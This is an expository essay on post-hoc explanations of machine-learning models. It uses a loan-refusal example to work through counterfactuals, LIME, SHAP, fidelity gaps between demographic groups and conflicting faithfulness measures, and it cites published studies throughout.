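# Explanations of machine-learning models as approximations, and what judging a model requires beyond them

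## What a post-hoc explanation is and what it is asked to do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Lenders, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to score people, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. People who build or regulate the models, or are affected by their decisions, therefore work from simplified accounts, such as a short list of important factors or a heat map over an image, and tend to judge from these whether the model's decision was reasonable.

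Suppose a loan applicant earns £30,000 a year, has held her job for five years and has missed one payment on an earlier debt. The lender's model gives her a low score, and the lender turns her down and sends her a letter giving three reasons: insufficient income for the amount of credit, length of employment, and delinquent credit obligations. The applicant is imaginary, but the reasons come from a sample form for American lenders that *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) reprints.

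She can learn from the letter which entries in her file counted against her, but not how much each one counted or how large an improvement would have been enough. Selbst and Barocas call this an outcome-based explanation, which gives the facts relevant to a decision but not the rules. They borrow an awkward case from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, in which a scoring system adds up points for eight features and an applicant falls one point short. All eight features could count as principal reasons, since a slightly better value on any of them would have got the applicant the loan.

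The lender gets little from the letter either. It already holds her file, and it wants to know whether the model works as intended across thousands of customers. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs refusal rates for different groups, which no single letter contains.

### Reading a model and explaining one

The *model* is a trained function. It takes an input (here her application, broken into features such as income) and returns a number, the *score*. The lender turns the score into a *label*, "approve" or "refuse", by setting a threshold. Suppose the whole model were this:

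score = income in thousands of pounds + 5 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments

with approval at 60 or more. Her score is 30 + 25 − 10 = 45, so the label is "refuse". The inputs that score exactly 60 form the *decision boundary*, the surface between applicants who get loans and applicants who don't, and she is 15 points short of it.

Nobody needs a separate explanation of that model, because a person can simulate it in her head. Selbst and Barocas, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, treat this ability as the minimum for understanding a model. People can also simulate short decision trees. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call explanations *intrinsic* when they come with the model's design, and *post-hoc* when they are computed afterwards for a model built without regard to explanation. They are wary of the term *intrinsic*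 because designers often constrain only part of a network and leave the rest opaque.

Even a small model can be too complex for a person to simulate. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights. A model is *inscrutable* when a person cannot follow its rules even when free to inspect them, and reading all 941 weights would not help a person follow this one. Anyone who keeps such a model can explain it only post hoc.

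A *local* explanation covers the model's output for one input, or for a few inputs close to it, while a *global* explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, still lists this distinction and the one between intrinsic and post-hoc among the usual ways to classify them. The refusal letter is a local explanation, so it doesn't show that the lender refuses everyone on £30,000. Under the formula above, an applicant with the same income, seven years in her job and no missed payments scores 65 and gets the loan.

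### The main forms

The formula makes it easy to see what each form of explanation contains, though nobody would bother with them for a model this simple.

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its importance to one output. Our applicant lost 10 points on income, 5 on employment and 10 on the missed payment compared with someone who earns £40,000, has six years in her job and has missed no payments. That other person is the *reference input*, and choosing a different one would change the numbers. Here we can find the contributions by subtraction, but for an inscrutable model the method has to estimate them. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. On a chest X-ray, the brightest colour might lie on the patch of lung that most raised the score for pneumonia.

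A *surrogate* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, over all inputs or near a single input. For example, the rule "refuse anyone who earns under £35,000 and has missed a payment" could be a surrogate for the lender's model if it matched that model for most applicants. Selbst and Barocas describe most methods of this kind as producing "a model of the model".

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for a model's output to change. For example, using the figures with which Wachter and colleagues introduce the idea, an applicant would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. In their definition, the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v, and would have returned p′ if those variables had been v′ and everything else had stayed the same.

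A feature can have a large attribution even when changing it alone would not change the decision. The missed payment lowered our applicant's score by as many points as her income did, but removing it from her record raises her score only to 55, and she still gets no loan. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from feature rankings, which explain a score. An applicant who receives only the ranking may not know what to do next.

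Counterfactuals have their own difficulty, which is that there are usually many of them. Three more years in her job would also have brought her to 60. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change, and so need a way of comparing thousands of pounds with years. Their suggestion is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), roughly how far a typical applicant lies from the middle of the range, and add up the results:

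d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the MAD is £10,000 for income and three years for employment, the extra £15,000 has a distance of 1.5 and the three extra years a distance of 1, so the method reports employment. If most applicants have been in their jobs for about the same time and the MAD for employment is one year, the three extra years have a distance of 3 and the method reports income, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Wachter and colleagues offer the measure only as a sensible first choice, and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) takes the objection further. One refusal might fit both "reduce your debt by $5,000 and raise your savings by half" and "find a job that pays $500 more a week", and which of these is the smaller change depends on how hard each would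 be for the applicant, which only the applicant knows.

### The world, the model and the explanation

Ordinary talk about "why she was refused" the loan does not distinguish between facts in the world, the model, and the explanation. The facts include what she earns and whether she would repay. The model takes a record of some of those facts and predicts others, and the explanation describes the model. "The missed payment took 10 points off her score" is a claim about the model. It could be true even if people who have missed a payment were no more likely to default than others, because how often they default is a fact about the world.

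Wachter and colleagues base their definition of an explanation on the philosophy of belief. In their example, a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would trust her less if she had been born in another month, but this only explains his belief and is no evidence about Capricorns. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) concludes that the causes of a computer system's decision are easier to find than causes in nature. A researcher can run a system again with a different salary as input but can't rerun the borrower's life with that salary. Physicists meet the same limit when they use models to study nature. According to *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), a researcher needs to draw on something beyond the model's own structure to connect its behaviour to underlying physical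 principles or causal mechanisms.

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model's input data are wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or outdated data. An explanation that names the ratio as the reason describes the model correctly. Aisha will spot the error only if the bank happens to give her a counterfactual that includes the cut-off, which she can compare with her own figures. Huang and Grote propose that the bank simply show applicants their records and ask whether they are right.

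In another of their cases, the record is correct and the general pattern may be too, but the pattern doesn't fit the person. A hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and his problem is too much iron.

### Two gaps

One gap is between the explanation and the model. Suppose the lender's model relied heavily on our applicant's postcode, and the method that generated her letter missed it. The letter would then be a false description, however sensible it looked. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Even a true explanation can reveal little about the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a counterfactual can be computed exactly, without approximation. But the statement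 about £45,000 fits countless models that treat other applicants quite differently. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative only if it rules out at least one of the models that the output alone had left possible.

The other gap lies between a description of what the model does and a verdict on whether that was acceptable. Suppose the lender closes the first gap by publishing the exact formula its model uses, which shows that a year in the same job is worth 5 points. This rule counts against people who recently left work to raise children or nurse a parent. It may still be defensible if long employment predicts repayment well enough, or the lender might have been able to drop it with almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody can find out from the formula, since it contains neither default rates nor the alternatives that the lender considered.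 A *normative judgement*, a verdict on whether a decision or the use of a model was reasonable, fair or permissible, requires such facts and some view of what lenders owe to applicants. Selbst and Barocas find that both technical methods and legal requirements stop at describing how the model operates. They argue that readers get from that description to a verdict mostly by intuition and without noticing.

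A regulator might conclude, after a proper inquiry, that lenders may refuse applicants on the basis of income, employment and payment history. If a lender's refusal letter cites only those factors but its model also used postcodes, the regulator has approved a rule that the lender does not follow.

### What people want explanations for

Developers want to find faults. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a hiring model whose explanation marks the word "Woman", in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", as important to its recommendation. They also describe a hospital that needed staff to enter patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience. Fairness statistics would not have caught that requirement, because they measure differences along attributes that somebody has already listed. Here an explanation is a useful hint, which a developer with access to the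 model can test. However, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that a post-hoc explanation may fit the observed behaviour and still have limited relevance to the underlying fault.

Applicants often want a way to get a different answer next time. This is usually called *recourse*, and counterfactuals have become the standard tool for it. Their weakness is the condition "everything else had stayed the same". Suppose our applicant acts on the £45,000 figure and finds a new job at that salary. Her years in the current job drop to zero, her score becomes 45 + 0 − 10 = 35, and she is further from a loan than before. The counterfactual was true of the model but was poor advice, because income and length of employment do not change independently in the world.

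She may instead want to contest the decision she already has. Huang and Grote define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This requires different facts from recourse, and usually in a less friendly setting, since the lender may prefer that she find nothing. Recourse depends on features she can change, while a complaint depends mostly on features the lender should not have used, such as race, which she generally can't change. In their example, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. A method that looks for the smallest change may report only the experience. Wachter and colleagues concede that a counterfactual in which race changes is evidence that race affected the decision, but one in which race stays fixed is no evidence that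 it didn't.

Finally, people want to judge whether the decision was justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, holds that most research on explainable AI serves this purpose. *Justification* means the considerations that show a decision, or the use of a model, to be defensible. Huang and Grote look for these at the level of the whole model and everyone it affects, and ask whether the model is reliable and its use fair and legitimate. Experts can measure reliability by testing the model on cases it was not trained on, without explaining any single output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, start instead from the individual decision. They argue that to blame or excuse a human decision-maker, we usually have to know the reasons that moved him, and a reason constructed afterwards may not be among them. On their view, our applicant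 can't tell from her letter whether she is right to resent the refusal.

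## How a simple explanation is fitted to a complex model

The usual way to explain a model that people can't interpret directly is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to it and report what the surrogate contains. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat any explanation of a model's output as a small model, which they call the *explanation model*. Whoever fits the small model must decide on which inputs it should imitate the large one, what form it may take and what counts as a good match. These decisions can change what the applicant's letter says, but she doesn't see them.

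### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for fitting a surrogate near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that a person can run, even without access to the model's insides. For our applicant, with her £30,000, five years in the job and one missed payment, it would go like this:

1. Make several thousand imaginary applicants by altering the entries in her file at random.
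2. Run the lender's model on each of them and record the score.
3. Give each imaginary applicant a weight that is larger the more closely they resemble her.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded scores, so that errors on the heavily weighted applicants count most.

The coefficients from the last step are the explanation. The weight of an imaginary applicant z is

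π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the real applicant, D is a measure of distance and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how fast the weights fall off. With σ = 1, somebody at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02 and hardly matters. With σ = 2 the same person has a weight of 0.37. LIME then picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the lender's model, L is the misfit and Ω is a penalty on complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of features and exclude any g that uses more. LIME deletes words from texts instead of altering numbers, and it greys out patches of images.

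LIME can reveal real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that a straight line may fit badly if the model bends sharply even close to the input.

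### How wide a neighbourhood?

An extreme case of such a bend shows what the width does. Suppose a model returns 1 (approve) for anyone who earns more than £40,000 and 0 for everyone else. Let x be income above £40,000 in units of £10,000, so the model outputs 1 when x is above 0 and otherwise 0. We explain it to somebody who earns exactly £40,000 by fitting a straight line a + bx over the interval from −w to w, with every point weighted equally. Least squares gives a = 1/2 and

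b = ∫ x f(x) dx / ∫ x² dx = (w²/2) / (2w³/3) = 3 / (4w)

The slope is 0.75 for w = 1, which covers incomes from £30,000 to £50,000, and 3 for w = 0.25, which covers £37,500 to £42,500. The applicant would need another £6,667 to move from a half to 1 on the wide fit and £1,667 on the narrow fit, although one extra pound would be enough in the model itself.

The line loses information about scale. The model jumps at one income and is flat everywhere else, while the line has a single slope, whose size depends on how far from the jump we chose to look. For somebody with an income of £45,000, the narrow interval doesn't reach the jump, so the slope is 0 and income appears not to matter at all. The wide interval does reach it, and the slope is 0.56.

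Comparing how well the lines fit doesn't help in choosing the width, because around £40,000 both explain exactly three quarters of the variance in the model's outputs, as would the line for any other w. So people use defaults. LIME's Python version sets the kernel width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The R version uses the square root itself, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*, a teaching text from Munich that treats the width as the most important part of defining a neighbourhood. Neither default depends on where the model's jumps are.

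### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides a model's output among the features by a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

The calculation needs a *value function* v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". Feature i then receives

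φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features. The second bracket is the change when feature i joins the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i, so a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders.

The order makes no difference for the lender's simple formula, so the Shapley values are the contributions we found earlier by subtraction (−10, −5 and −10). They add up to −25, the difference between our applicant's 45 points and the reference applicant's 70.

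Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights that depend on how many features are present, not on closeness to the applicant. With ten features, a combination with one feature present gets the same weight as one with nine (0.1), while a combination with five gets about 0.0014. An exact calculation for d features needs 2ᵈ combinations, over a million for twenty features, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples them.

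The uniqueness theorem takes the value function as given, so the user has to choose one. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the missing value has to be replaced. One option is to use the value from a single *reference input*. Another is to average the model's output over values from many people, whether or not those values fit the applicant's other entries (the *interventional* value function). A third is to average only over people who share the applicant's known entries (the *conditional* value function). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function but, to make it computable, assume that features are independent, which makes it equal to the interventional one.

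The two averages can differ on whether the model appears to use a feature. Suppose a model approves people with high incomes and uses no other information. Half the population has a high income and lives in a rich postcode, and the other half has a low income and lives in a poor one. For an approved applicant, the interventional method gives income 0.5 and postcode 0. The conditional method gives each 0.25, because postcode predicts approval as well as income does.

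That seems to strongly favour the interventional method, but the method has to run the model on rich people in poor postcodes, who don't exist in this example, and a more complicated model might predict anything for them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that researchers still disagree. Some recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while others reject it for risk management. The paper concludes that every attribution depends on assumptions and that every study should state its own.

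### Two faults

Suppose a lenient lender refuses applicants only if they have missed a payment and have also spent less than a year in their job. A strict lender refuses them if either is true. Both lenders refuse an applicant with both faults. We compare him with a reference applicant who has neither fault, and count a refusal as 1.

When the faults are added to the reference applicant one at a time, the lenient lender refuses after the second fault and the strict lender after the first. Each fault comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each fault's Shapley value is 0.5 for both lenders. Yet if the applicant with both faults stays in his job until the year is up, the lenient lender will give him the loan and the strict one will still refuse.

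The explanation has lost the *interaction*, the way the effect of one fault depends on the other. A least-squares fit to the four possible combinations of faults loses it too, giving each fault a coefficient of 0.5 for both lenders. Only the constant term differs (−0.25 for the lenient lender and 0.25 for the strict one), and explanations seldom show it. Any method that must express the decision as a sum, with one number per feature, cannot represent "both" or "either". SHAP values can leave much more undetermined, since *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that without a limit on a decision tree's depth, they give no reliable information about the tree's other decisions.

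With a different reference, the two lenders' explanations differ. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x₁x₂, which is the lenient lender's rule if 1 stands for a fault. Against a reference with neither fault, each fault gets ½, but against one with only the first fault, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. So if the reference applicant has missed a payment but has a steady job, the method attributes the lenient lender's refusal entirely to the short employment. The strict lender would have refused this reference applicant too, so there is no difference to divide and both faults get 0. All of these numbers are correct. Neither lender's rule determines which reference to use, so the person who sets up the method chooses which comparison the applicant hears about.

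An explanation can give pairs of features their own numbers, and Sarpong and Commey describe several of these interaction indices. Adding the outputs with both faults and with neither, then subtracting the output with each fault alone, gives 1 for the lenient lender and −1 for the strict one. But twenty features make 190 pairs, and a letter with 190 extra numbers is no longer a simple explanation.

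### Eight methods as one

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all do what they call *local function approximation*. Each looks for

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Each of the eight methods disturbs the input x₀ with random noise ξ from a distribution Z and finds the simple model g whose average error ℓ against the complex model f is smallest. In all eight, g is linear, and only the noise and the error measure differ. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) switch features on and off and compare outputs. The gradient methods, popular for images, use continuous noise and compare slopes. Han and colleagues list several methods that don't fit this scheme, including Grad-CAM, which is also popular for images.

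The scheme differs from LIME as people run it. A model with on/off inputs can't strictly approximate a model with continuous inputs, and LIME software doesn't test its fit on fresh samples, so it may overfit the samples it drew.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the distance between f and the best available simple model. For example, a linear explanation of the £40,000 rule must be wrong by at least a half somewhere near the threshold, because a line has no jump. If f is linear, the distance is zero and the theorem no longer implies any error. They propose this case as a test, in which a good method should return the model itself.

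Several well-known methods fail, though I doubt that "fail" is the right word. On the lender's formula, gradients return the coefficients 1, 5 and −10. LIME and KernelSHAP, with zero as the reference, return each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value, which gives 30, 25 and −10. The missed payment has the largest number in absolute value on the first list and the smallest on the second. The second list adds up to her 45 points, so somebody who wants to know where her score came from might well prefer it, but somebody who wants to know how many points one more year in the job would add needs the first.

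The scheme also helps explain why methods disagree. Han and colleagues explained predictions for 100 inputs at a time, using data on life expectancy and home-equity loans, and then changed the features that each method had ranked as important or unimportant. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that scale or remove features did best. When they added a little continuous noise, plain and smoothed gradients did best, so the ranking of methods depends largely on the test.

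Grouping ages into bins can change the explanation of a model's prediction without changing the predicted label. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on American census data to predict who earns over $50,000. Without retraining it, Patel then replaced the ages it received with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins. With three equally wide bins, every age under about 41 became 29.2. The predicted label changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people examined. But depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% had a large change in the SHAP value for age with no change of label. A change counted as large if it was greater than 95% of the changes produced by rerunning SHAP with a different random seed.

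LIME's number for age changed by more than it varied between reruns in only two of the six binning schemes. However, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next, so this variation could have hidden shifts in the other four. The order of the features hardly changed under either method. Patel also points out that the rounding changes the model's input, so the explanation method isn't solely responsible for the shift.

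### Fidelity, and for whom

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write it as

fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

where B is the black-box model, E is the surrogate and L is a measure of agreement, such as 1 when the labels match and 0 when they don't. It says nothing about whether the model is right about the world. High fidelity doesn't make an explanation unique either. Both lines for the £40,000 rule, if we read anything above a half as "approve", match the model's label at every income in their intervals. Their fidelity is 100% and they still give different advice.

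Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates. For each demographic group, they measured fidelity as the percentage of cases in which the explanation's label matched the model's. The table gives the average difference between groups, in percentage points.

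| Data (people) and outcome | Groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Decision tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (48,842), income over $50,000 | sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Law students (20,427), passing the bar | race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care (21,139), death | sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Defendants (6,150), reoffending | race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

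Average fidelity for LIME and SHAP was above 85% throughout, so a developer who checked only the average would have noticed little wrong. Among the law students, LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21.4 points below average for the worst-served group. SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used every feature, but only because its values are defined to add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

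These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and its surrogate approves 60% of men and 58% of women. The model's approval rates differ by 10 points but the surrogate's differ by only 2, and the missing 8 points are the surrogate's extra error on women. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the missing amount always equals the difference between the surrogate's errors on the two groups.

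A more robust way of fitting LIME reduced but did not eliminate the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets. In a simulation of law school admissions, larger gaps led to less equal decisions, though the simulation's figures for how much explanations sway people came from studies of a different task.

Later work has mostly tried to find the cause of these gaps. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people and varied one factor at a time. A shortage of training data from one group produced gaps of at most 1.6 points. When a feature's relation to the outcome differed strongly between the groups, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network but stayed below 1 for logistic regression. In the census data, where the link between working hours and income differs by sex, neural networks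 still had gaps of about 7 to 8 points after training on equal numbers of men and women.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) put more of the blame on the explanation methods. They applied six methods to five language models, partly on pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". All six could show significant differences between the sexes, even when the models had been trained only on balanced data. I don't think this conflicts with the study by Mhasawade and colleagues. They used LIME throughout and varied the data and the model, so those were the only causes they could find.

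*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, uses the term "double jeopardy" for patients who face both discriminatory predictions and unreliable explanations of them. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. In the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, yet for the worse-served sex it was only 6.9 points below average. The average lies closer to the larger group's figure, so the worse-served sex must have been men, who made up about two thirds of the sample.

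Differences in explanation quality between social groups can also arise when a language model turns the computed numbers into sentences. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports 19 such differences in how accurately the text described the prediction. None occurred with the two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Smaller models made mistakes on particular feature values, which some groups had more often than others. In one dataset about employees, GPT-4o mini wrote that people with outside job offers "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

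## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The two straight lines fitted to the £40,000 rule both had a fidelity of 100%, but they gave the same applicant different advice. An explanation can therefore match all of a model's labels without being a true account of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people.

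An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Some developers train a separate component to write explanations, using explanations written by people as examples. The component learns what good explanations look like, so its text will usually be plausible, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", so that word was a faithful explanation of its output, though no reader would accept it as a reason to think that a post is about atheism.

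Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, whereas an implausible one might have raised suspicion.

### Why looking at an explanation is not a test

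Jacovi and Goldberg argue against checking an explanation by asking experts whether it looks right. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. Experts can only compare the explanation with their own view of the task, so they give an accurate explanation a low rating when the model's reasoning is poor, and rate an inaccurate one highly if it sounds sensible.

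They also reject judging faithfulness by comparison with "gold" explanations, such as the words that human annotators think should decide a case. We need faithful explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes, and a model that gets a case wrong may well have ignored those words.

An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their results improve. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

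Professionals still judge explanations by how they look. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use post-hoc methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They considered results to be in conflict when the methods gave different top features, put them in a different order or showed them pushing the prediction in opposite directions. All but one thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable between methods.

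Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) to models trained on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, holds seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score single pixels.

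Some of the milder results are less reassuring than they look. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found more agreement between methods when they counted only how many of the top five features two explanations shared. But the dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

A conflict between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. Gradients and SHAP gave different lists for the lender's formula, and both were correct answers to different questions. A user still has to pick one, and Krishna and colleagues ran a second study to see how people choose. They showed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. In 33% of the answers, people cited a method's theory or publication date, and in 32% they preferred the explanation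 that better matched their intuition. One participant objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". A neural network can use all seven features, so the participant was judging plausibility.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

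### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Measures of faithfulness are meant to assess an explanation without relying on the reader's opinion. They usually involve altering the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) begins with three such measures. In all three, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the output being explained. For a refused applicant, a higher s(x) means a stronger case for refusal.

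*Infidelity* applies to a feature attribution φ. We subtract a random change I from the input. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding up the products gives the drop in score that the attributions predict. The measure is the average squared difference between this prediction and the actual drop:

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Low values are good. The other two measures apply to a *rationale* R, a set of features that an explanation picks out as important without giving them numbers. (People often turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its largest few features.) If x_R is the input with only those features kept, and x₋R is the input with only those features removed, then

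sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x₋R)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when it receives only the rationale, so lower values are better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the model receives the input without the rationale, so higher values are better.

Now take the applicant who has missed a payment and is new in his job, whom the lenient lender and the strict lender both refuse. Each sends a letter that names only the missed payment. Counting a refusal as 1 and replacing a removed fault with a clean entry, we get:

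| Lender | Missed payment removed | Comprehensiveness | Only missed payment kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (both faults needed) | approves | 1 − 0 = 1, passes | approves | 1 − 0 = 1, fails |
| Strict (either fault enough) | refuses | 1 − 1 = 0, fails | refuses | 1 − 1 = 0, passes |

The two lenders' letters are identical, but each is faithful by one measure and unfaithful by the other. The lenient lender's refusal depended on the missed payment, but the missed payment alone would not have produced it. The missed payment was enough for the strict lender to refuse, but that lender would have refused even without it.

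The conflict comes from the interaction between the faults. It can't arise with the lender's original formula, where every feature adds or subtracts its own points, because the features whose removal lowers the score most also contribute the most when kept. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence between parts of the input among the assumptions behind tests of heat maps, but are careful not to endorse it.

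Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which all three measures conflict. A model with four on/off features gives an input a score of 20, and switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and take the two largest features of each as its rationale:

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
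|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions scores best on one of the three measures. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features make the worst rationale of the three on both other measures.

### Do the measures agree in practice?

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at Capital One, 2023) compares measures of faithfulness on ordinary tabular data, because contrived examples might exaggerate how much the measures disagree. The team trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of five datasets and explained them with three attribution methods, each with four choices of reference input. They also included random numbers as a worthless explanation and, for the logistic regressions, the true contributions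 (each coefficient times the feature's value). They then ranked all the explanations by three measures of faithfulness and found little consensus among the rankings.

One experiment tested three measures of faithfulness on sets of explanations whose correct ranking was known in advance. It started with the true feature contributions and swapped explanations between cases, a few at first and eventually all of them, so that each set was less faithful than the last. The first measure disturbs features in order of importance and tracks how fast the model's performance drops. Its scores got steadily worse, as they should. The scores from the *prediction gap on important features* (PGI), which adds noise to the top k features and records how far the output moves, did not. The third measure scored each set of explanations by its similarity to the other sets, and its scores hardly changed until half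 the explanations were wrong.

PGI scores also depended on the metric's settings. Barr and colleagues used PGI on a spam dataset to compare reference inputs for a single attribution method. A set of examples from the opposite class scored best for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k. With one kind of noise, the random numbers scored better than the explanation based on medians.

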